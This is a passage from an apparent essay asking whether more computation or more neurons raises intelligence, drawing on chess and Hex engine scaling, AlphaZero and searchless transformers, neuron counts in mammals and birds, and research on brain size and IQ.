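1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent. In 2016, the program Komodo had a rating of 3358, and the world champion Magnus Carlsen had peaked at about 2882, so Komodo should score about 94 percent against him. If it won 94 percent of single games, it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. (Ratings from different lists aren't directly comparable, which also applies to the figures below.)

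A traditional chess program examines each of its possible moves, each reply, each answer to that reply and so on. It scores the final positions with a formula that counts pieces and other features, and assumes that each side chooses its best move. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so each extra ply (one move by one side) would multiply the work by about 35. But once the program has found one strong reply to a bad move, it can reject the move without examining the other replies. At best, this method, called alpha-beta pruning, reduces the factor from 35 to about 6.

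Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a special-purpose chess computer that could examine 160,000 positions a second by 1980, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. In the late 1970s, Thompson made versions of Belle play each other. A version that looked four plies ahead scored 16 out of 20 against one that looked three ahead, a lead of about 240 rating points. A five-ply version scored 14.5 out of 20 against the four-ply one, a lead of about 170 rating points. In a longer experiment with depths of four to nine plies, the gains shrank above a rating of about 2000. Thompson later recalled that programs of that time gained about 100 rating points for every doubling in speed.

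The 1980 world championship for chess programs provides some of the best evidence for the hardware view. Belle tied with Chaos, which examined fewer moves and chose them more carefully. Belle then won the playoff easily. *Computer Chess and Search* calls this result perhaps the best evidence up to that time that deeper search more than makes up for a lack of knowledge.

But the gains shrink as the search grows. When an experimenter ran a later program, Houdini 3, against copies of itself, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move gained 303 points. Going from 128,000 to 256,000 gained 136, and going from about 2 million to 4 million gained 79.

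IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had 480 special chess chips working in parallel. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, reports that each chip could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions a second, so together they could in theory have examined about a billion. The machine usually examined no more than about 200 million, because chips often had to wait for work. Some of that work was also wasted, because when chips examined several replies at once, one chip's result could make the others' work unnecessary. Hsu, who designed the chips, called speed "secondary", though still important.

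Better software later made the special hardware unnecessary. One experimenter estimated that Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, would be rated about 3000 on a home computer from 1997, when Kasparov's rating was about 2860.

### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess from the rules alone. It uses a neural network instead of a scoring formula written by people. For any position, the network gives a probability p for each move and a prediction v of the game's result.

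AlphaZero uses these outputs to guide its search. It follows one line of play after another from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that AlphaZero hasn't tried often. The network scores the new position at the end of each line, and the scores influence which moves AlphaZero tries next. When the search ends, AlphaZero plays one of the moves it has tried most.

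Training also uses the search to improve the network. AlphaZero plays against itself, and after each game the training adjusts the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result, π is the share of the search that went to each move, and the sum covers all the moves. (There is also a small penalty for large parameters.) The first part teaches the network to predict results. The second teaches it to guess at once what the search took a long time to find. The next search then starts from better guesses and finds better moves.

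AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the strongest programs of the time, after four hours of training. In a match of 100 games, the fully trained version won 28 and drew 72, which is a lead of about 100 points. It examined fewer positions per second than Belle had in 1980:

| Program | Positions per second | How it scores a position |
|---|---|---|
| Belle, 1980 | 160,000 | Formula in special circuits |
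| Deep Blue, 1997 | About 200 million | Formula in special chips |
| Stockfish, 2017 match | 70 million | Formula written and tuned by people |
| AlphaZero, 2017 match | 80,000 | Trained network |

AlphaZero may have used as much hardware as Stockfish, or more. It ran on four chips designed for neural networks and did far more arithmetic for each position than Stockfish did. Training used 5,000 such chips to play practice games and 64 newer ones to adjust the network. Stockfish had 64 processor threads but only 1 gigabyte of memory for positions it had already examined, which may have held it back. Still, AlphaZero's approach of judging positions well worked better than Stockfish's approach of examining as many as possible.

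### A network that plays without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, removed the search altogether. They had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in each position from 10 million human games, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. They then trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict those scores. The transformer scores every legal move and plays the best one without examining the opponent's possible replies.

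The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs may exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more than people do, and that people tend to resign lost positions while programs play on. It also had trouble finishing games it was clearly winning, so the researchers used Stockfish to help it choose among winning moves.

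They also ran a tournament that included two older programs with and without their search:

| Player | Tournament rating |
|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2025 |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | 2259 |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2299 |
| AlphaZero's value network alone | 1992 |
| AlphaZero with 400 lines of search per move | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network alone | 2418 |
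| Leela Chess Zero with 400 lines of search per move | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, about 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 |

Leela Chess Zero is a public project based on AlphaZero's method. Search added 478 points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's. But Leela's network without search came within about 50 points of AlphaZero with search, so better training and design can replace most of the benefit of searching 400 lines of play.

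Stockfish did the transformer's searching in advance by scoring the training moves, which took about 8,864 days of processing, or 24 years. Few of the positions in a new game appear in the training data, so the transformer can't have memorised the answers. It must have learned rules that approximate the results of a search, although it still plays worse than Stockfish.

Ruoss and colleagues also compared small networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. Layers work one after another, so a network with more layers computes in more steps. A network with 2 layers solved 55 percent of a set of chess puzzles, one with 16 layers solved 81 percent, and one with 32 layers solved slightly fewer, 80 percent.

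*CHSM8* (2026) found a similar result for a chess model called ChessLFM, whose rating rose from 1687 to 2001 when it searched for about 30 times as long per move, or about 63 points per doubling. On the same scale, the best recent networks without search rate between 2230 and 2580, so a better network raised the rating more than searching 30 times as long did. But the strongest programs still combine search with a network. In April 2026, Stockfish rated 3652 and Leela 3444 on a leading computer chess list, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), and Stockfish now uses a small network to score positions too.

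### Felten's straight line

Ed Felten, a computer scientist, drew a more general lesson from chess on the blog of CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. The ratings of the best programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the quality of algorithms both grew exponentially. If designing smarter machines is like this, an AI's intelligence, I, would grow at a rate proportional to log I, and after a time T it would reach only about T log T, barely faster than a straight line. In the LessWrong essayist's model, the rate is proportional to I itself, so growth is exponential. Felten didn't claim to know which model is right, but he found diminishing returns very plausible.

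One problem with this argument is that Elo is a logarithmic scale. If we ignore draws, every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a straight line in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether the returns diminish depends on whether we care about Elo or the odds. Draws also compress the scale among the strongest players, as Silver and colleagues note. And Felten's line combines better hardware with better software, so we can't use it to separate their effects.

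### Training and thinking in Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the effect of computation more directly. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins. There are no draws, and the board can be any size. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training, and had those versions play each other.

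Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute (the computation used to set a network's parameters) added about 500 Elo points. Jones says that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time, though 500 points per tenfold increase works out to 70 percent. Each step up in board size took seven times as much compute to play perfectly, so 10,000 times the compute would extend perfect play by only four or five board sizes. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar relations between compute and rating in Connect Four and Pentago.

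Jones notes that a simple game would also give a win rate of two thirds. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and whoever has the highest number wins. Jones thinks the match with Hex may be a coincidence. If Hex did work like this, it would be a good case for parallel hardware, because drawing numbers divides perfectly among processors. But both players in this game draw from the same range of numbers. A player whose range stopped below its opponent's would lose however many it drew, and critics believe roughly this about chickens.

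A program can also use more inference compute, the computation that goes into choosing each move. Jones varied this by letting networks examine between 1 and 512 positions per move. On the 9 × 9 board, ten times the training compute could replace about 15 times the inference compute with no change in playing strength. For example, a network that examines 150 positions could play equally well with only 10 if it had ten times the training. Playing strength stays the same as long as C^1.18 × S does, where C is training compute and S is inference compute. This trade is no longer possible once the search is down to a single position.

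A network is trained once but runs inference at every move. If training takes as much computation as a million moves, ten times the training takes another 9 million moves' worth and cuts the computation for each later move by fourteen fifteenths. The extra training therefore reduces total computation after about 9.6 million moves. Jones was surprised that training and search computation traded off so evenly, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

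*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) points to another tension between the two kinds of compute. If the relations it reports for Connect Four and Pentago also apply to chess, AlphaZero could have used the same training time better with a network up to 100 times larger. But a larger network takes longer to score each position, which matters when each move has a time limit.

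Searching longer can make up for only some missing training. When Jones increased the number of positions one network examined, its rating rose and then levelled off. Poorly trained networks can level off well below perfect play.

### How heuristics change the value of hardware

If a search seriously considers b moves at each step, examining N positions takes it about log N / log b plies ahead. Multiplying the hardware by 10,000 adds the same number of plies whatever the search started with, but that number depends heavily on b:

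| Moves considered at each step | Extra plies from 10,000 times the hardware |
|---|---|
| 35 (every legal move) | 2.6 |
| 6 (alpha-beta pruning at its best) | 5.1 |
| 2 (a very selective search) | 13.3 |

A heuristic that picks out promising moves lets the same hardware search much deeper. Modern programs search very selectively, and one programmer in *Computer Chess Strength*, a discussion among chess programmers, says that an extra ply often takes less than twice the time but adds only about 50 rating points, partly because a selective search sometimes skips the right move. The heuristic therefore has to be good as well as selective. AlphaZero's heuristic seems to have been good, since Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time.

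Faster search can help very little when a program chooses badly among the moves it finds. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) explains that Stockfish at its lowest skill setting still looks far ahead but is programmed to often pick a worse move from its list. In 1,000-game tests at this setting, reported in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), a version with a tenth of a second per move scored 51 percent against an equal opponent and 45 percent against one with 100 times as long. The extra time was worth only about 40 rating points, whereas Thompson's old rule would predict more than 600. The handicap is artificial, but it is the closest chess equivalent of the fast chicken.

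At the other extreme, a network that always picked the best move without search would gain nothing from it either. Faster hardware helps most between these extremes, when a player's heuristics are good enough to find promising moves but still wrong often enough for search to correct them.

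## Larger mammal brains: rodents, elephants, apes and humans

An experimenter can give a chess program more hardware without changing anything else. That isn't quite possible with a mammal, but evolution has repeatedly enlarged mammal brains, and the heaviest now weigh about 100,000 times as much as the lightest. Whales and elephants have the largest brains, so they would be the smartest animals if intelligence depended on brain size alone.

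But two brains of the same mass can have very different numbers of neurons, so we first need to know how many neurons the extra tissue contains.

### Counting neurons in soup

For decades, textbooks said that the human brain had 100 billion neurons and ten times as many glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell. In 2007, the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent asked senior colleagues where these numbers came from. Most believed the figures were well established, but none could name a source, as Herculano-Houzel recalls in *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009). The human brain has about 86 billion neurons on average, and about as many other cells.

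That figure comes from the isotropic fractionator, a method Herculano-Houzel and Lent published in 2005. Researchers preserve the brain, cut it into pieces, and grind each piece in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. Each neuron has one nucleus, so researchers can count nuclei instead of cells. They add a dye that makes DNA glow, shake the resulting liquid until the nuclei spread evenly, and count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope. They then use an antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons to find what share of the nuclei came from neurons.

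Suppose the soup has a volume of 20 millilitres, and a sample of 40 nanolitres contains 100 nuclei. The soup is 500,000 times as large as the sample, so it contains about 50 million nuclei. If the antibody marks 30 percent of them, the piece of brain had about 15 million neurons.

In the older method, stereology, researchers cut intact tissue into thin slices, count the neurons in small boxes placed at random, and multiply the density by the volume of the whole region. With enough samples, the two methods agree well. Dissolving the tissue into a soup is quicker and avoids the problem of neuron density varying across the brain, but it destroys all information about how the neurons were connected, which could matter more than their number.

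### What a larger brain adds

Herculano-Houzel's group used such counts to work out how brain mass grows with the number of neurons. Within a group of related animals, the relation is roughly

brain mass = c × (number of neurons)^a

where c and a are constants. If a is 1, a brain with twice as many neurons weighs twice as much. If a is larger than 1, the neurons take up more space as the brain grows.

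For six rodent species, from the mouse to the capybara, the group found that the exponent *a* was about 1.55, so doubling the neurons makes the brain 2.9 times as heavy. Their first estimate for primates was close to 1. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent estimates of 1.13 for primates and 1.29 for a wide range of other mammals. At 1.13, doubling the neurons makes the brain about 2.2 times as heavy.

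The capybara, the largest living rodent, has 1.6 billion neurons in a brain of about 75 grams. A capuchin monkey has more than twice as many, about 3.7 billion, in a brain of 52 grams.

A rodent with 86 billion neurons, as many as a person, would have about 54 times as many as a capybara. Since 54^1.55 is about 480, its brain would weigh about 480 times the capybara's 75 grams, or 36 kilograms. Even a sperm whale's brain weighs only 8 to 10 kilograms. Herculano-Houzel's group calculated that a rodent with 100 billion neurons would have a brain of over 45 kilograms and a body of 109 tons. By their primate rule, the same number of neurons would need a brain of 1.45 kilograms in a body of 73 kilograms, which is close to a real person. They concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain.

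The giant rodent's weight is a rough estimate because it extends a rule from six species to a brain with 54 times as many neurons as the highest count among them. The 2025 formula for non-primates in general gives a weight of only about 6 kilograms for a brain with 86 billion neurons. The primate advantage is much larger in the cortex. By the same paper's formula for the cortex alone, a non-primate with as many cortical neurons as a person would need a cortex of about 19 kilograms, around 15 times the weight of ours.

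Some larger brains have hardly any more neurons than smaller ones. A brown bear's cortex is about ten times the size of a cat's but has roughly the same number of neurons, around 250 million, according to Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells*. A golden retriever's cortex has 623 million.

In *Brain Size Predicts Problem-Solving Ability in Mammalian Carnivores* (2016), Benson-Amram and colleagues gave zoo animals from 39 species a latched box with food inside. Bears opened it nearly 70 percent of the time, more often than any other family. Nobody would have predicted this from their neuron counts, but the test may have favored bears because they are strong and fond of food.

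### The elephant's extra neurons

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.4 g | 71 million | 14 million |
| Rhesus macaque | About 90 g | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Chimpanzee | About 450 g | About 28 billion (prediction) | 6 to 7 billion |
| Human | About 1,460 g | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
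| Long-finned pilot whale | About 3,600 g | No count | 37 billion (stereology) or 3.5 billion (prediction) |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The predictions in the table use the scaling rules for primates and for whales and their hoofed relatives.

*Why AI may not foom* quotes Herculano-Houzel's earlier prediction that humans have more neurons than any other animal, and that this might be enough to explain our abilities. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues later counted the neurons in the brain of one adult male elephant and found three times as many as in an average human brain (*The elephant brain in numbers*, 2014).

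In the elephant's brain, 97.5 percent of the neurons were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Most mammals have about four neurons there for every one in the cortex, while the elephant had 45. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues suspect that elephants need so many to control their trunks, which have no bones and can bend in any direction. The elephant's cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human one but had only a third as many neurons.

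They took this as support for the view that intelligence depends on the number of neurons in the cortex. This may be right, but it is a retreat from Herculano-Houzel's earlier proposal that ability depends on the neurons of the cortex and the cerebellum together. On that measure, elephants should be well ahead of people. If we can choose which neurons to count after seeing the results, we can make the theory fit almost any animal.

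The newer version gives elephants a sensible rank, above baboons and slightly below chimpanzees. But to test this version properly, researchers would have to count an animal's cortical neurons and predict how well the animal should do on a set of tasks before giving it those tasks.

### Do pilot whales have more neurons than we do?

Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, examined the brains of ten long-finned pilot whales from a hunt in the Faroe Islands. Using stereology, they estimated that the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, has 37.2 billion neurons, almost twice as many as researchers have estimated in humans with the same method. They concluded that the number of neurons in the neocortex can't explain why humans are smarter than whales.

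Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think such counts are far too high. They put half of a minke whale's brain through the soup method and doubled the result, which gave 3.2 billion neurons in the cortex. An earlier study using stereology had estimated 12.8 billion. Their figure is close to what they expected for a non-primate cortex of that size.

They blame the difference on small samples. They calculate that the earlier minke study, which counted at most 215 neurons in each brain, averaged less than one neuron per counting box. Mortensen and colleagues counted about 200 neurons per whale, so each counted neuron represented nearly 190 million.

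Small samples can't be the whole explanation, though. A random sample of 200 neurons has an error of only about 7 percent, and the estimates for all ten pilot whales were between 29 and 46 billion neurons. The method would need a consistent bias, such as choosing dense parts of the cortex too often, to give a result ten times too high in every whale.

The soup method could be biased too. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues argue that their counting must be sound because their count of the other cells roughly matches the earlier study's. But if the antibody had failed to mark three quarters of the neurons, they would have mistaken 9.6 billion neurons for other cells. That would have raised the count of other cells by only about 8 percent, too little for anyone to notice.

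There is no sign that this happened, and the minke whale fits the pattern of pigs, giraffes and other relatives of whales. The lower count is probably more accurate, but it comes from a single animal, and nobody has yet used the soup method on a pilot whale brain.

Even with a reliable count, we wouldn't know how much each neuron can do. Minke whale neurons have fewer branches and fewer points of contact than those of giraffes, and Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues suggest that the whale neurons may use much of their energy to keep the brain warm. We also know little about how well pilot whales reason. If they do have 37 billion cortical neurons, then either neuron count doesn't determine intelligence or pilot whales are much smarter than anyone has shown.

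### Comparing primates

Primates are a better comparison because their brains follow roughly the same plan. *Overall Brain Size, and Not Encephalization Quotient, Best Predicts Cognitive Ability Across Non-Human Primates* (Deaner and colleagues, 2007) used an overall score for each kind of primate, based on many earlier laboratory tests. Species with larger brains generally scored higher, and cortex size predicted scores no better than whole-brain size.

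The encephalization quotient is the ratio of an animal's brain mass to the brain mass expected for its body size. Humans have the highest quotient among mammals, at about 7, which helps to explain the measure's popularity. It assumes that a large body needs a lot of brain to run it, so only the excess is available for thinking. But capuchins have a much higher quotient than gorillas and do worse on cognitive tests. The minke whale is also evidence against the assumption. It has only about 88 million neurons outside its cortex and cerebellum, no more than much smaller relatives have, and these seem to be enough to run a body of several tons.

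The primate results are good evidence that brain size and ability are correlated, but weaker evidence that larger brains cause greater ability, because the apes at the top of the ranking also grow up more slowly and live longer than most monkeys. The apes are closely related too, so a single change in a common ancestor could have given several of them both a larger brain and some other advantage.

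### Brain volume and test scores in people

Comparing people with each other avoids some of these problems. *Meta-Analysis of Associations Between Human Brain Volume and Intelligence Differences* (Pietschnig et al., 2015) combined 88 studies with more than 8,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Earlier estimates were higher, partly because researchers were less likely to publish weak results. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave et al., 2019) used brain scans of about 13,600 British adults and found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test.

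A correlation of 0.24 between brain size and IQ means that brain size accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores (0.24 squared). Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average, or roughly a tenth larger, would on average score 3.6 IQ points higher. If you picked two people at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher IQ about 58 percent of the time.

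The relation between brain size and intelligence in humans doesn't seem to be just a side effect of growing up in a richer or healthier family. *The Causal Influence of Brain Size on Human Intelligence* (Lee et al., 2019) compared siblings and still found a correlation of about 0.18.

It is less clear what this tells us about enlarging a brain. Grace (2015) points out in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* that people differ partly because they carry different harmful mutations. She compares them to rocket cars of the same design, some of which have broken fuel tanks. Fixing a fuel tank makes a slow car much faster, but it doesn't show how to improve on the best car. A mutation might likewise make someone's brain both smaller and less efficient, in which case simply adding tissue wouldn't help.

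Volume is also only a rough guide to the number of neurons. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says its writer knows of no one who has checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review of the research, reports that the number of cortical neurons varies by a factor of two or more between people. In one study of people whose IQs are unknown, it ranged from 7.2 to 14.4 billion, and the person with the fewest had hardly more than a chimpanzee.

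The Astral Codex Ten essay also suggests why extra neurons might help a person solve a puzzle that doesn't depend on remembering more facts. A brain has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several. With too few neurons, the concepts interfere with each other, and learning to solve one problem can make a brain worse at another. More neurons would reduce this interference and give the brain more possible solutions to choose from as it learns. This is speculation about brains, but it would mean that extra neurons can help without making a brain search faster or store more.

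### Guppies with larger brains

In the most direct test, Kotrschal and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred some guppies for large brains relative to their bodies and others for small ones. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed in relative size by about 9 percent.

The researchers then trained the fish to tell two symbols from four in order to find food. Large-brained females learned this better than small-brained females, but there was no clear difference between the males. The larger brains also had drawbacks. Large-brained males had guts about 20 percent smaller and large-brained females about 8 percent smaller, and the large-brained fish produced 19 percent fewer offspring in their first brood.

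Marhounová and colleagues (2019) later used the soup method on females from these lines. The large-brained females had more neurons at about the same density, so selection had enlarged the brain without much changing how it was built.

This is good evidence for the hardware view, because the researchers chose which fish to breed by brain size and not by how well they learned. Healy and Rowe (2013) doubted the conclusion, arguing that a fish might do better on such a test for other reasons, such as hunger or being less nervous. Breeding for brain size could also have changed the wiring unnoticed. The improvement was small, so the experiment can't show how much more a further increase in brain size would help.

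### Three times the size of a chimpanzee's

*Why AI may not foom* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that evolution, working without insight, got from apes to humans with no sign of diminishing returns. He notes that human brains are "merely three times too large" for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex six times too large. Humans don't have a hundred times a chimpanzee's computing power or a thousand times as many genes, yet they can build things a thousand times as impressive.

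Yudkowsky argues that a small change in the brain had a large effect. That change could include better design as well as greater size, so his argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim it is sometimes reduced to, that tripling an ape's brain makes a human.

The change from ape to human brains looks small. A human brain weighs about 3.2 times as much as a chimpanzee's, and its cortex has about 2.5 times as many neurons. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, our brains got larger mainly because the rapid growth of the fetal brain continues into infancy, which required changes in the activity of only a few regulatory genes.

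The figure for the prefrontal cortex is doubtful. Herculano-Houzel cites measurements from 2002 that found the human prefrontal cortex no larger than expected relative to the rest of the cortex. Donahue and colleagues (2018) found it proportionally larger than in chimpanzees, but only by a factor of about 1.2. If the whole brain is three times its expected size, these findings make the prefrontal cortex between three and four times its expected size.

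The essayist raised a different objection, that the comparison credits brains with the results of schooling. Hunter-gatherers have the same kind of brain as engineers, the essayist argued, but they can't build things a thousand times as impressive as a chimpanzee's, and some may be unable to count. This goes too far, because hunter-gatherers have made bows, boats, sewn clothes and poisons, while wild chimpanzees make little more than sticks for catching termites. But the essayist is right that much of the difference between a chimpanzee and an engineer has built up since humans evolved large brains.

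### Wiring and childhood

Some researchers, including the anthropologist Ralph Holloway in *Molecular Insights into Human Brain Evolution* (2005), think that changes in the brain's organisation were at least as important as its growth as it evolved. One candidate for such a change at the time was a large, spindle-shaped neuron that seemed to occur only in apes and humans, and in greater numbers in humans. Biologists have since found it in whales and elephants, so it can't explain much by itself.

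The connections between language areas are a better candidate for a human difference that brain size doesn't explain. Rilling and colleagues (2008) compared brain scans of humans, chimpanzees and macaques, and found that in humans a bundle of fibres called the arcuate fasciculus reaches much further into the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain. But brains tend to reorganise as they get larger, so even this difference might be partly due to size.

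Human brains also develop for longer, which gives them more time to learn while their connections are still easy to change. In the earlier baking comparison, this would count as more training, and a chimpanzee's brain could benefit from it without getting any larger.

### Learning from the whole species

Others think the main difference lies outside the individual brain. Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests measured physical skills, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities and using a stick to reach something. Others measured social skills, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution.

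| | Physical tests | Social tests |
|---|---|---|
| Children | About 68 percent | About 74 percent |
| Chimpanzees | About 68 percent | About 35 percent |
| Orangutans | About 59 percent | About 35 percent |

The children did no better on the physical tests, which suggests that a larger brain does not simply make them better at everything. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have special skills for learning from others, which later let them acquire the rest of their culture's knowledge.

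The children had some advantages, since the experimenters were human and the children had grown up among people who often point and demonstrate things. But the children's brains were far from mature, while many of the apes were older. The tests therefore provide little evidence about whether adult brain size matters, though they suggest that a human's lead over a chimpanzee starts with learning from other people.

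Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI on LessWrong, thinks that size matters but that language was the decisive change. He estimates that a human brain gets about ten times as much training computation as a chimpanzee's, with a factor of three from its size, a factor of two from its longer development, and a little from better architecture. Language also lets people learn from a summary of what everyone before them found out, whereas a chimpanzee learns almost entirely from its own life. The amount people can learn from therefore grows with the population.

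Cannell puts a chimpanzee's own experience at about 10⁸ seconds and a human's at 10⁹. The chimpanzee figure is only about three years, which seems low for an animal that can live for decades, but his argument doesn't depend on it. If thousands of people can each pass on even a little knowledge, what they share soon exceeds what anyone could discover alone.

Another participant asked why such a change should happen only once. They argued that one person would easily beat any number of chimpanzees at science, even if the chimpanzees worked together at enormous speed. If scaling up a chimpanzee's brain made language possible, scaling up a human's might do the same for something equally important. Cannell replied that a larger brain would bring new skills and knowledge, but not automatically another change as fundamental as learning from a whole species.

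Neither of them can settle this from the history of apes, because that history contains only one such jump. If language was a threshold, a modest enlargement of the brain could have had an enormous effect by taking our ancestors across it, and the next enlargement might have a much smaller effect. Yudkowsky would then be right about how little the brain had to change, but the jump would not be a good guide to what happens next.

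### Telling the explanations apart

One way to separate brains from culture is to raise an ape among people. Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues (1993), in *Language Comprehension in Ape and Child*, tested Kanzi, a bonobo who had grown up with people who used spoken English and a keyboard of symbols. He responded correctly to 72 percent of 660 spoken requests, many of them unusual ones that he couldn't have learned by heart, compared with 66 percent for a two-year-old girl. A human upbringing can do a lot for an ape, but Kanzi never spoke in full sentences, as the girl later did.

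Human children can create a language together even when they haven't inherited one. Deaf children in Nicaragua had no shared sign language until new schools brought them together from the late 1970s. They began with the gestures they used at home, and within a couple of decades younger pupils had turned these into a language with its own grammar. Apes learn only part of a language even when they are surrounded by it. Culture may explain most of what humans have achieved, but something in the human brain has to explain why we have so much culture.

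People with very small brains can help to show whether human abilities depend on brain size. In *Biological Foundations of Language* (1967), Lenneberg described people with a rare form of dwarfism whose brains weighed about as much as a chimpanzee's. He reported that they could learn to talk at least as well as a normal five-year-old. *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human relative from Indonesia, had a brain of about the same size and seems to have made stone tools. Both cases suggest that human wiring matters even in a brain much smaller than ours. This evidence would be stronger if we knew how many neurons these brains had, since a small brain with tightly packed neurons could have more of them than a chimpanzee's brain.

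The cleanest experiment would enlarge an ape's brain and change nothing else, and some researchers have begun similar work in smaller animals. Xing and colleagues (2021) gave mice ARHGAP11B, a gene found only in humans and their extinct relatives that makes the developing cortex produce more neurons. The mice grew a larger cortex and did better on tests of flexible memory. Shi and colleagues (2019) gave rhesus monkeys the human version of another gene, MCPH1. The monkeys' brains matured more slowly but weren't noticeably larger, and the monkeys did better on a test of short-term memory, though only five took it.

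Size is part of the answer if results like the mouse one hold up, and so is a longer childhood if results like the monkey one do. Heide and colleagues (2020) also put ARHGAP11B into marmosets, small monkeys whose cortex is normally almost smooth, and the cortex grew larger and began to fold. They ended the pregnancies before birth for ethical reasons, so nobody knows whether the marmosets would have been smarter.

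## Chickens, crows and parrots: small brains with different abilities

Crows have small brains but do about as well as apes on some tests. So a small brain doesn't by itself make an animal stupid, though it is partly why a chicken seems like a good example of a stupid animal.

The pallium is the upper part of the forebrain, and in mammals it includes the cortex. Birds don't have a cortex like ours, but their pallium is its counterpart. Comparing a chicken's pallium with a cleverer bird's can help show whether chickens lack neurons or something else.

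### More neurons per gram

In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues used the soup method from the last section on 28 bird species. They report that the brains of parrots and songbirds (which include crows) contain on average twice as many neurons as primate brains of the same mass. A macaw's brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and a macaque's is the size of a lemon, but the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’* (2016).

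Parrots and songbirds also have a larger share of their neurons in the pallium than most animals. Using the same counts, *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that for every neuron in the cerebellum, parrots have 1.6 in the pallium, songbirds 0.98, other birds 0.7 and mammals 0.26. Elephants have nearly all their neurons in the cerebellum.

Chickens are among the "other birds". Ströckens, Neves and colleagues (2022), in *High associative neuron numbers could drive cognitive performance in corvid species*, counted neurons in chickens, pigeons, ostriches and three corvids, members of the crow family. They used four birds of each species and half of each brain, so the table doubles their averages:

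| Bird | Mass of pallium | Neurons in pallium | Neurons per milligram | Neurons in associative areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | 0.7 g | 80 million | 118,000 | 62 million |
| Chicken | 0.9 g | 124 million | 145,000 | 91 million |
| Ostrich | 15.0 g | 416 million | 27,000 | 248 million |
| Hooded crow | 4.6 g | 604 million | 135,000 | 476 million |
| Carrion crow | 4.3 g | 672 million | 156,000 | 544 million |
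| Rook | 4.2 g | 817 million | 197,000 | 660 million |

The associative areas are two large regions, the mesopallium and nidopallium, that mostly combine information from other parts of the brain. Only a small part of them receives signals directly from the senses.

A heavier pallium can have fewer neurons. The ostrich's weighs 3.5 times as much as the carrion crow's but has fewer. The chicken's neurons, however, are packed almost as densely as the crow's. The crow has 5.4 times as many pallial neurons as the chicken because its pallium is five times as heavy, even though its body weighs less than a third as much.

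### Which neurons matter

Ströckens and colleagues think corvids are clever because they have many neurons in their associative areas. With only four birds per species, their study found no clear difference in the total number of pallial neurons between ostriches and two crow species. But the crows had about twice as many neurons as the ostriches in the associative areas, and no more than the ostriches in the hyperpallium, which mainly handles vision.

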